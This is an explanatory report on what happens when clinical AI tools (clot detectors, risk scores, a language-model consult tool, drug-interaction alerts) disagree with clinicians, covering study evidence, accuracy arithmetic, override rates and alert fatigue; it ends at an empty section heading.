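# Who should have the final say when an AI system and a domain expert disagree: evidence from hospitals

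## What it means for an AI system and a clinician to disagree

Hospitals use AI systems to warn about prescriptions, estimate risks, read scans and comment on treatment plans. In nearly all of these uses, a clinician receives the system's output and decides what to do. Sometimes the clinician would do something other than what the output suggests, and the hospital needs a rule, written or unwritten, for what happens next.

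A patient comes to the emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot stuck in the arteries of the lungs, and orders a CT scan with a dye that turns the blood vessels white. A radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sections for a clot, which appears as a dark patch inside a white vessel. An AI system has already processed the same images. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes one large academic health system where the software, when it detects a clot, moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious spot. The software and the radiologist disagree if, for example, she looks at that spot and sees no clot.

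Missing an embolism or diagnosing one that isn't there could kill the patient. More than 30% of people with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment. But the usual treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause major bleeding, and a patient without a clot would take that risk with no benefit.

From here on, a disagreement means a case in which the AI's output differs from the clinician's judgment or intended action. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way and adds that it doesn't imply that the software is an agent with views of its own.

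### Four kinds of adviser and the roles they hold

The simplest kind of adviser is a fixed rule. For example, the record system shows a warning whenever a doctor orders two drugs that are listed as dangerous together. CITI Program, a training organisation, lists drug-interaction and allergy alerts among the typical examples in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Such a system doesn't learn from data, and many people wouldn't call it AI, but it is relevant here because hospitals have many years of experience with doctors who dismiss its warnings.

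A risk score is a number from a statistical model, such as a 12% chance that a patient on the ward will need intensive care within a day. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government data brief, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive models in 2024, up from 66% the year before. A score conflicts with a clinician's judgment only indirectly, when the hospital sets a threshold, say 10%, above which somebody must act. Without that threshold, a nurse who thinks the patient looks fine hasn't contradicted the 12% estimate.

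Image readers take in a scan and return a finding. The clot detector in the opening case is a neural network trained on more than 15,000 expert-annotated scans. Its output is either "clot" or "no clot", so it is easy to see when a radiologist disagrees with it.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can comment on a whole consultation. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses one in a tool called AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever the clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red appears as a pop-up that the clinician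 must acknowledge before going on.

In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician credits the AI tool with catching a child's heart defect that she says she would have missed on any other day; a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One success is little evidence of how the tool affects the average patient. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of AI Consult with about 9,700 patients. They found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days (2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without).

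A hospital can use the same software in different ways. As an adviser in the narrow sense, it gives an opinion to the person who decides. As a second reader, it examines the same case as the clinician, and a disagreement prompts another look. As a sorter, it changes only the order of the work, which FDA calls computer-aided triage and notification. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time such sorting saves on lung-clot scans. The clot detector in the opening case is a sorter and also, through its heat map, something close to a second reader. The difference matters when the software misses a clot. If it only sorts, the scan keeps its old place in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, so the harm is a delay. If the radiologist has come to rely on it as a second reader, she may read the scan less carefully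 because the software found nothing.

Finally, a system can decide alone, with no clinician reviewing the case before its output takes effect. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease from images, and they regard such cases as exceptions. No disagreement can arise when the decision is made, because nobody else has given an opinion. It can arise only later, if an eye doctor examines the patient and reaches a different conclusion.

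### What the two can disagree about

Whether the patient has a clot is a question of fact, and later evidence can often settle it. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that specialists at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, reviewed every scan on which an AI clot detector and the radiologist had disagreed. When only the AI had flagged a clot, the specialists sided with the radiologist 85.6% of the time. So the radiologist in the opening case is probably right.

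That answer doesn't apply to every scan, though. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, researchers ran a detector on 1,534 heart scans that weren't taken to look for lung clots. On 15 of them, the software flagged a clot that the radiologist had not. Ten of those flags were real clots the radiologist had missed, and the other five were wrong.

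Some factual disputes stay open anyway. For *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, three senior radiologists discussed each scan on which readers differed, and the researchers excluded those on which the three could not confidently agree. Those patients either had a clot or didn't, but nobody could establish which. (Excluding them probably flatters the accuracy figures as well, since they are the hardest scans.)

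A disagreement over treatment can remain when everyone accepts the facts. Pozzi and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a 75-year-old has a small clot in a minor branch of the lung arteries, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while the doctor prefers to give none and watch the patient closely. The diagnosis is not in dispute, but the research on such small clots is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

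If Dr. Parker watches the patient and the patient recovers, that doesn't show that the drug would have been worse, because nobody can see what would have happened with it. Likewise, if the patient took the full dose and bled, the recommendation may still have been the better choice given what was known at the time. A trial with thousands of similar patients could show which option works better on average. That would be good evidence for the next patient, but it wouldn't show who was right about this one. It's also possible that neither was right, and Dr. Parker might reconsider after seeing the AI's output and choose a short course of the drug, which neither had proposed at first.

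Hospitals that want to judge treatment advice ask experts. In the Kenyan trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 of the language model's red alerts and rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. These ratings are useful as informed opinion about the advice, but they do not show that patients did better, and the trial found no evidence of that.

The third source of disagreement is how much a risk matters to the patient. Dr. Parker and the AI system could agree that the full dose cuts the chance of a dangerous clot from 4% to 1% and raises the chance of a serious bleed from 2% to 5% (these numbers are invented), and still disagree about whether to give it. The two chances add up to 6% either way, so the choice depends entirely on which event the patient would rather avoid. The patient in the case fears bleeding after a bad experience with blood thinners. Someone whose brother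 died of an embolism might choose the opposite, and no later scan could show that either of them was mistaken. Software that returns "treat" has a relative weighting of clots and bleeds built into it, whether or not anyone chose that weighting deliberately. The closest thing to an error here is a wrong belief about what the patient wants, which can be checked by asking the patient.

A disagreement can be about both the diagnosis and how to act on it. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi and Jongsma) describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The doctor suspects the stomach and plans an outpatient visit, while the AI system flags a high probability of a heart problem and advises admission. Tests will show whether the heart was the cause, but not whether admission was the right decision. It can be sensible to admit patients with a one-in-five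 chance of a heart attack, even though four in five turn out to be fine. A hospital that logs those four as AI errors is treating a judgement about risk as a diagnostic mistake.

### Terms for what people do, and for how good the AI is

An override is a decision to act against the AI's output after seeing it. A radiologist who studies the AI's heat map and still reports "no clot" has overridden the system. If she had signed the same report without opening the alert, she would have disagreed with the system but not overridden it.

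A clinician defers when she adopts the AI's output in place of her own judgement. For example, a radiologist unsure about a faint shadow might report a clot because the software flagged one. Clinicians often follow the AI's advice only in part. In the Kenyan trial, they followed it fully after 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts, partly after 57.3% and not at all after 23.2%.

A decision right is the authority, granted by an institution or by law, to decide what happens in a case. AI Consult's red pop-up forces the clinician to read the advice, but the clinician still holds the decision right and can acknowledge the alert and carry on as before.

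Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led one to reject it. For example, a radiologist might see that an artery is clear but report a clot anyway because the alert is orange. An observer would find it hard to distinguish this from sensible deference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's positive flags in the second year than in the first, which could mean that they had learned when to trust the flags or that they had stopped questioning them.

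The remaining terms describe accuracy. *Advancements in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in the Radiological Detection*, a review, reports that one clot detector has a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 94.8%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, so out of 1,000 scans with a clot, it flags 933. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, so out of 1,000 scans without a clot, it clears 948 and raises a false alarm on 52. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, which is 89.5% for this detector.

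Prevalence is how common the condition is among the patients tested. For example, Imaging Technology News' *Incidental Pulmonary Embolism on Chest CT* describes a study with 40 unsuspected clots in 3,003 chest scans, a prevalence of 1.3%. It has a large effect on the predictive value. The detector's 89.5% is only possible if about a third of the scans in its test contained a clot. With the same sensitivity and specificity, rarer clots give very different results:

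| Scans with a clot, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 299 | 35 | 89% |
| 100 | 93 | 47 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 51 | 15% |

The software is equally good in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row more than five in six of its flags are false. A detector for unsuspected clots therefore needs a much higher specificity. The same review describes one with a specificity of 99.8% and a sensitivity of 91.6%. At ten clots per 1,000 scans, it would produce about two false flags instead of 51 and have a predictive value of 82%. Sensitivity can also be much lower in use than in a favourable test. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, an evaluation at a large hospital, the software caught only 65.6% of the unsuspected clots on the scans it analysed.

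The positive predictive value usually overstates the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement. It covers all flags, including those for obvious clots that the radiologist also sees, whereas in a disagreement a trained person has looked and found nothing. At Northwell, only about one in seven of these disputed flags were correct.

### Why the question has become harder

Penda Health moved from rule-based reminders to a language model in about six years. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its record system to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other quality work, this raised adherence to the guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules were narrow and gave little help with history-taking or diagnosis. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that commented when a clinician asked. Since January 2025 the model has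 reviewed every visit at several points, from the first complaint to the treatment plan.

When a clinician disagrees with a rule about a dose, she can look the dose up, and anyone can read the rule. When she disagrees with a language model about whether a child with a cough needs an antibiotic, a single red box on her screen may combine disagreements about what the child has, what works for it and how much risk is acceptable. She has also seen the child, whereas the model has only what she typed. The model gives a reason, but as Pozzi and colleagues point out, the more kinds of evidence a system takes in, the harder it is for a doctor to see how much weight each one carried.

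These broader advisory systems are becoming more common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports survey results showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI (the family that includes language models) in their patient records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. These figures count any use of it, not only comments on care. US regulators have also made some room for more direct advice. The law already excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and in January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which software is excluded, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One change, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the FDA will not enforce its device rules against software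 that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. When a doctor and the software disagree, however, it is often about whether only one option is appropriate.

The AI system can also change without looking any different to the clinician. Penda designed AI Consult so that its staff can switch to another model without changing the traffic-light display, and stronger models than GPT-4o came out soon after the first study. If they do switch, a clinician who has learned over several months which red alerts she can safely dismiss may be relying on that experience with a system that no longer makes the same mistakes.

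## How to find out which of the two is right

Siding with whichever of the two is right more often can still mean picking the wrong side in many disagreements. Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 95% of cases and a doctor in 90%, and that their mistakes are independent, so a case that one gets wrong is no harder than average for the other. Out of 1,000 cases, the doctor gets 100 wrong, and the AI gets 95 of those right. The AI gets 50 wrong, and the doctor gets 45 of those right. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 95 + 45 = 140 cases. The AI is right in 95 of these, or 68%, so a hospital that always sided with it would pick the wrong side in almost a third of disagreements.

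In practice, mistakes are rarely independent, because a blurred scan is hard for everyone. If both are wrong in *b* cases per 1,000, the AI is right in (100 − *b*) / (150 − 2*b*) of the disagreements. If mistakes were independent, *b* would be 5. If *b* is 30, the two disagree in only 90 cases and the AI is right in 70 of them, or 78%. Shared mistakes therefore strengthen the case for siding with the more accurate party, but they also leave 30 patients per 1,000 with a wrong answer that nobody contests.

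Data from a skin cancer study fit this pattern. In it, 109 doctors diagnosed images of moles, first alone and later with an AI system's answer and explanation. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, tabulated 1,508 of these readings. They describe the AI's and the doctors' correctness as independent because the doctors gave their first diagnosis without AI advice. But both were wrong in 150 readings, whereas independent mistakes would have produced only about 100. The same moles can be hard for both to diagnose, even if the doctor hasn't seen the AI's answer. The AI and the doctor disagreed in 505 readings, and the AI was right in 359 of those (71%).

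Information that only one side has can change which side is more likely to be right. Suppose that in 40 of the 140 disagreements above, the doctor has learned something from the patient that isn't in the record, such as a fall that morning, and that she is right in 30 of the 40. The AI is still right in 68% of all the disagreements, but in only 25% of those 40 and 85% of the other 100. The software can likewise have the advantage if it has processed an old blood test that the doctor never opened. Asking why the two disagree can therefore be more useful than knowing how often each is right.

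### Which side said yes

Accuracy figures also hide the direction of a disagreement. Take a disease that 1% of patients have. The AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while the doctor has 85% and 97%. If their mistakes are independent among the sick and also among the healthy, 100,000 patients divide up like this:

| Who flags the patient | Have the disease | Don't have it | Chance of disease |
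|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 135 | 4,802 | 2.7% |
| Doctor only | 85 | 2,821 | 2.9% |
| Both | 765 | 149 | 84% |
| Neither | 15 | 91,228 | 0.02% |

For the top row, the AI flags 900 of the 1,000 sick patients, and the doctor misses 15% of those, or 135. The AI also wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 healthy patients, and the doctor clears 97% of those.

When the doctor and the AI disagree, the negative diagnosis is right about 97% of the time. The doctor is more accurate overall (about 97% against 95%) and is right in 62% of disagreements. But when only she flags a patient, she is nearly always wrong, because the disease is rare.

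When a disease is common, whichever side flags it is more likely to be right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. When only the AI flagged a cancer and a consultant did not, the AI was right in 157 of 236 readings (67%). When only the consultant flagged one, the consultant was right in 66 of 83 (80%). If the same consultants and software made mistakes at the same rates in a population where 1% of women had cancer, the AI would be right in only about 2% of the cases that it alone flagged. A hospital therefore can't apply a study's figures for who is right in a disagreement without adjusting for how common the disease is among its own patients.

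How often the AI is right also depends on the doctor's seniority. Counting disagreements in both directions, the AI was right in 55% of those with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents.

### How likely is likely enough

A 2.7% chance of disease doesn't mean that the doctor should dismiss the AI's flag. That depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Call the harm of following up a healthy patient C_FP (for "false positive"), the harm of missing a sick one C_FN ("false negative"), and the probability of disease *p*. Following up costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and doing nothing costs *p* × C_FN. Following up is better when

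*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) uses a threshold of this form and cites a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer for it.

Among patients whom only the AI flags, about 36 are healthy for every one who is sick (4,802 divided by 135), so following them up is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. For patients whom only the doctor flags, the threshold is about 33. A hospital that investigates every patient its doctors flag, but lets doctors dismiss the AI's flags without a further check, is therefore treating almost equal risks very differently. When both flag the patient, following up is worthwhile even if a miss is only a fifth as bad as a false alarm.

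The answer also depends on what "following up" involves. A missed cancer is easily 36 times as bad as a colleague spending two minutes on a second look at the scan, but it may not be 36 times as bad as an unnecessary operation. A hospital can often start with the second look, which raises or lowers the probability of cancer before anyone has to consider operating.

### Finding out afterwards

To fill in a table like the one above with real numbers, a hospital needs a reference standard, which is later evidence that shows who was right. Goh and colleagues had a fairly strong one. Biopsies had confirmed every cancer, and the women without cancer had either a benign biopsy or two years without a cancer diagnosis.

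Often nobody orders the test that would settle the disagreement. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* checked 11 cases in which software had flagged a broken rib on an X-ray and the radiologist's report mentioned none. These cases were chosen partly because the patient happened to have had a CT scan during the same visit. Doctors tend to order CT scans for patients they are worried about, so such a sample probably contains a higher share of real fractures than the dismissed flags as a whole, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. A hospital that counts every unchecked flag as a false alarm makes the opposite mistake. Testing a random sample of the dismissed flags would avoid both mistakes.

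How long it takes for the disease to show which side was right can depend on how the disagreement was resolved. In a trial at five English hospital trusts, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identified 53 patients with lung cancer whose X-ray was marked abnormal by the software but normal in the radiology report. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal, though some of the 53 may have waited longer because their tumours were harder to find. Checking outcomes after three months would have missed at least half of these cancers.

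The same trial is a good test of expert review. Experienced radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report differed, and saw nothing that required action on 21,511 of them. Doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers in that group, or about one per 380 X-rays. That is less than half the rate in the whole trial, so the reviewers' judgement was informative, though not conclusive. The reviewers didn't necessarily make a mistake in all 57 cases, since a tumour can be invisible on an X-ray or grow afterwards.

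Treatment can also change the outcome that the hospital is using as evidence. Suppose software warns that a patient will deteriorate overnight. If the doctor overrides the warning and the patient deteriorates, the log will show that the AI was right. If she acts on it and the patient stays well, the log will show a false alarm, even though her treatment may have prevented the deterioration. Over many patients, the software will look most accurate on the wards where doctors ignore it.

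When no test is available, hospitals can ask a panel, but its members may lean towards an answer they have already seen. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* guarded against this by having two senior radiologists read all 229 CT scans without access to the AI's output or the earlier readings. A third settled any difference they couldn't resolve by discussion. The two later looked at the scans again with the AI's output, but this second look was used only to study errors. For everyday use, *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking the second reader a plain question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without saying what the AI or the first doctor thought.

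A lopsided verdict is hard to interpret if the adjudicator may have known which answer came from the software. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, software and radiologists' reports differed in some way on 546 of 650 scans, and the adjudicating radiologist sided with the original report on all but two. The software may have been that poor, but an adjudicator who gave a colleague the benefit of the doubt could have produced much the same result.

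### 499 disagreements about ears

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports what clinicians did when an AI system contradicted them. Three professors and ten residents at a hospital in Seoul each looked at 100 images of eardrums and decided whether each showed one of two diseases or neither. Three months later, they looked at the same images again with the AI's answer. Of the 1,300 first diagnoses, 499 differed from the AI's.

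The clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of the 499 cases and rejected it in the rest. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and 31.7% of the cases where they rejected it.

The gap between those two percentages is easy to misread because the clinicians chose which answers to reject. The published counts imply that the AI was right in about 89% of the 499 disagreements, including roughly two-thirds of the ones where clinicians rejected its answer. The clinicians rejected the AI's answer more often when it was wrong, but they still reached only 412 correct diagnoses, compared with about 445 if they had accepted every answer. Junior residents did worst when they rejected the AI's answer, with 8 of 48 cases correct, while professors were correct in 11 of 26.

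These results probably make the AI look better than it is. "Correct" meant matching the label that two ear specialists had given the image, so a professor who disagreed with them would have been marked wrong even if she was right. The researchers also discarded every image on which the two specialists differed, which removed many of the hard cases, and did not record how many there were. The same two specialists labelled the images used to train the AI, so it had learned to reproduce the judgements of the people who decided which answers were correct.

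The fixed order of the sessions adds some noise. In 33 readings, a clinician first gave the same correct answer as the AI, then a wrong one three months later. The AI is very unlikely to have caused these changes. Some clinicians who appeared to accept the AI's answer may likewise be people who would have changed their minds anyway.

Other tasks give the opposite result. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them (88%). A majority of seven is harder to outperform than one clinician, but the contrast is still large enough that a hospital should be wary of using a figure from another disease.

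### Four ways to end up wrong

The skin cancer data show where the remaining mistakes come from. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024), in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, drew attention to errors that earlier studies had mostly ignored. They call it "conflict" when the doctor and the AI disagree and "confirmation" when they agree. Either is "true" if the AI is right and "false" if it is wrong. A true conflict error occurs when the AI is right and the doctor keeps her wrong diagnosis. A false conflict error occurs when the doctor is right at first but changes her diagnosis because the AI wrongly disagrees. A false confirmation error occurs when both are wrong and the doctor keeps her diagnosis.

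In their reply, Wies and colleagues added a fourth type, in which both are right and the doctor then switches to a wrong answer. They also argued that the errors mean little without the corresponding successes, and counted both:

| Before the doctor saw the AI's answer | Doctor ended up right | Doctor ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was right | 199 | 160 (true conflict error) |
| Only the doctor was right | 82 | 64 (false conflict error) |
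| Both were wrong | 19 | 131 (false confirmation error) |
| Both were right | 795 | 58 (true confirmation error) |

The doctors made 413 errors with the AI, down from 509 without it, but only 224 of the 413 began as disagreements. Even a perfect rule for settling disagreements would have left the other 189 uncorrected. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee (2025) describe false confirmations, where the AI's answer matches a doctor's wrong diagnosis, as exceedingly difficult to detect, which makes sense because agreement gives nobody a reason to look again. False confirmations made up more than two-thirds of all errors in an experiment with 11 doctors and 330 diagnoses of ear infections, reported in Rosenbacke's (2025) thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*.

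The table also shows how well the doctors could tell good advice from bad. They changed their diagnosis in 55% of the cases where only the AI was right, and only slightly less often, in 44%, where only they were right. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked 20 doctors to predict whether immunotherapy would control a patient's lung cancer. The doctors followed 74.5% of the AI's correct suggestions, but lung cancer experts also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones, and non-experts 63.6%. The clinicians in the ear study did much better, perhaps because the study had excluded ambiguous images. When they first disagreed with the AI, they accepted about 85% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

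Among the 15 best doctors in the skin cancer study, errors rose from 26 without the AI to 38 with it. That could mean good doctors should be slower to defer to the AI. The rise may also be partly luck, because people selected for doing very well in one round tend to do a little worse in the next anyway.

### Whether the doctor adds anything

A doctor can be less accurate than the software and still have information that it lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for such information and applies it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding from the gut. It compares doctors' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% turned out to need urgent treatment, died or came back within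 30 days. Judged by those outcomes, the doctors' decisions were correct in 55% of cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct in 60% of cases and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine facts, so that the score can't distinguish them.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
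3. Count how many decisions are now wrong, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.
4. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled versions, the doctors must be using something beyond the nine facts.

Most swaps make no difference, for example because the doctors admitted both patients. Out of 1,000 identical pairs, 44 were informative because one patient was admitted, the other was sent home, and only one of them had a bad outcome. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the right one. Chance would almost never produce this result. A doctor might have asked about blood thinners, for example, which aren't part of the score.

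The result shows that doctors know something the score leaves out, but not that they should overrule the score. A newer system that also processes the doctor's notes might pick up the same information, so a hospital would have to repeat the test for each system. The method also needs patients whose inputs to the software are nearly identical, and they are hard to find when the input is a whole CT scan. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome. If admission prevents some deaths, some admissions that look unnecessary were correct.

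Shah and colleagues also object that extra knowledge is useful only if it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. They combined the readings of five radiologists with an AI model's estimates on 500 chest X-rays, and looked at the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model differed most. When both kinds of error were treated as equally bad, the radiologist's opinion made no difference to the best decision in about 11% of those cases. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a miss, it made no difference in 97%, although the radiologists knew just as much. The correct answer was taken to be the majority view of the other four radiologists, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Similarly, learning that a bleeding patient takes blood thinners doesn't change the decision if the risk score already indicates admission, but it could if the score indicates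 sending the patient home.

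## Drug alerts and alert fatigue

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software usually checks the order against the patient's allergies, other prescriptions and kidney function, and shows a warning if one of its rules applies. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning.

Doctors override most warnings about drugs that interact badly. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found a rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The two reviews pooled different studies, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that doctors have become more receptive to the warnings.

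Whether the doctors were right to override depends heavily on the type of alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors later went through patients' charts and judged whether each override was appropriate. The study-by-study figures give these ranges:

| Type of alert | Alerts that prescribers overrode | Overrides that reviewers considered appropriate |
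|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Allergy alerts often concern a patient who has already taken the drug without a reaction, so dismissing them is usually sensible. Kidney alerts warn that a patient's kidneys may be too weak for the drug or dose, and doctors dismiss them about as readily but with much less justification. In a three-year study at a 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers approved 96.5% of allergy overrides and 98% of duplicate-drug overrides, but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related advice.

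Some of the spread in the table comes from which overrides the researchers chose to examine. The 0% for interactions comes from an intensive care study of overrides in which the doctor had called the warning inaccurate. Reviewers' criteria also affect the results. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care and considered 68.2% appropriate. The doctors' most common reason was that they would monitor the patient, but they left evidence of doing so in only 36% of those cases, according to Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*. A reviewer who accepts a promise to monitor as a good reason will therefore approve some careless overrides.

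Still, harm does seem to be more common after overrides that the reviewers judged inappropriate. In another intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Reviewers who knew what had happened to a patient may have judged the override more harshly. Even after an inappropriate override, the patient usually had no recorded harm, so a doctor who learns from experience will get little warning that she is dismissing the wrong alerts.

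### What a high override rate means

Suppose 1% of drug orders are dangerous, and an alert system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe orders. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are correct, or about 8%, so a doctor who never made a mistake would override 92% of them. That is close to the pooled override rate for interaction alerts, so a rate this high doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are careless or that the system misses many dangerous orders.

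The share of appropriate overrides can mislead in the same way. A doctor who dismissed all 1,080 alerts without reading them would be right 990 times, so reviewers would approve 92% of her overrides even though she had let every dangerous order through. The high approval rates for allergy alerts show that most of those alerts are unhelpful, but not that doctors read them. To check whether doctors respond to the alerts that matter, a hospital has to count how many of the dangerous orders they changed after the alert.

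A low rate of appropriate overrides is more informative. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts and that only 85 of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate. If the sample is representative, at least 55% of all kidney alerts were right, even if every alert the doctors accepted was wrong. False kidney alerts therefore can't excuse most of those overrides, though false alerts of other kinds might.

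### Alert fatigue and how to measure it

False alarms of other kinds might explain them. Kidney alerts made up only 2% of the alerts in that study, and a doctor who has clicked through dozens of useless warnings may click through the next one whatever it is about, which is called alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, list three mechanisms that researchers have proposed: alerts overload the doctor's attention, she gets used to them, or she stops trusting them. The idea comes from fields such as aviation, where psychologists once called it the "cry-wolf effect". Hussain and colleagues mention a 1997 plane crash that happened after control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it so often went off for no reason.

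Cho and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode an average of 70%. The 40 may have been tired of alerts, or they may have treated more patients with kidney disease and known the drugs better. Reviewers rated the most frequent overriders' decisions to override as slightly less appropriate than other people's, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

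Researchers rarely say what would count as fatigue. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, which was the number of alerts. Override rates aren't a good substitute, because a doctor may have other reasons for dismissing a warning. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should produce similarly high override rates for every type of alert. If doctors handle most types well but wrongly dismiss one, they may be underestimating that particular risk. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly might help, but showing them fewer alerts wouldn't.

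One proposed way to detect alert fatigue is to record how often doctors respond appropriately when the alerts are new, then look for a large and lasting fall, after allowing for other causes such as seasonal workload. The idea is sensible but still needs testing, and a hospital that switched its alerts on ten years ago can probably no longer record a baseline. Newton and colleagues (2026), who studied junior hospital doctors, recommend also asking clinicians about their experience of fatigue.

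Overrides are hard to count accurately. A doctor might dismiss a warning about heart rhythm and then order a follow-up ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* gives this as an example of an alert that worked but was logged as an override. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that measured acceptance both by counting clicks and by checking the chart for later changes. In one, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by chart review, though some doctors would have made those changes without any alert.

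Counting clicks can also overstate how often doctors accept alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many doctors cancelled an order after an alert and later entered it again. The study counted this as an override if the doctor re-entered the order within 48 hours, whereas a count of clicks would have recorded an accepted alert.

### The 39-fold overdose

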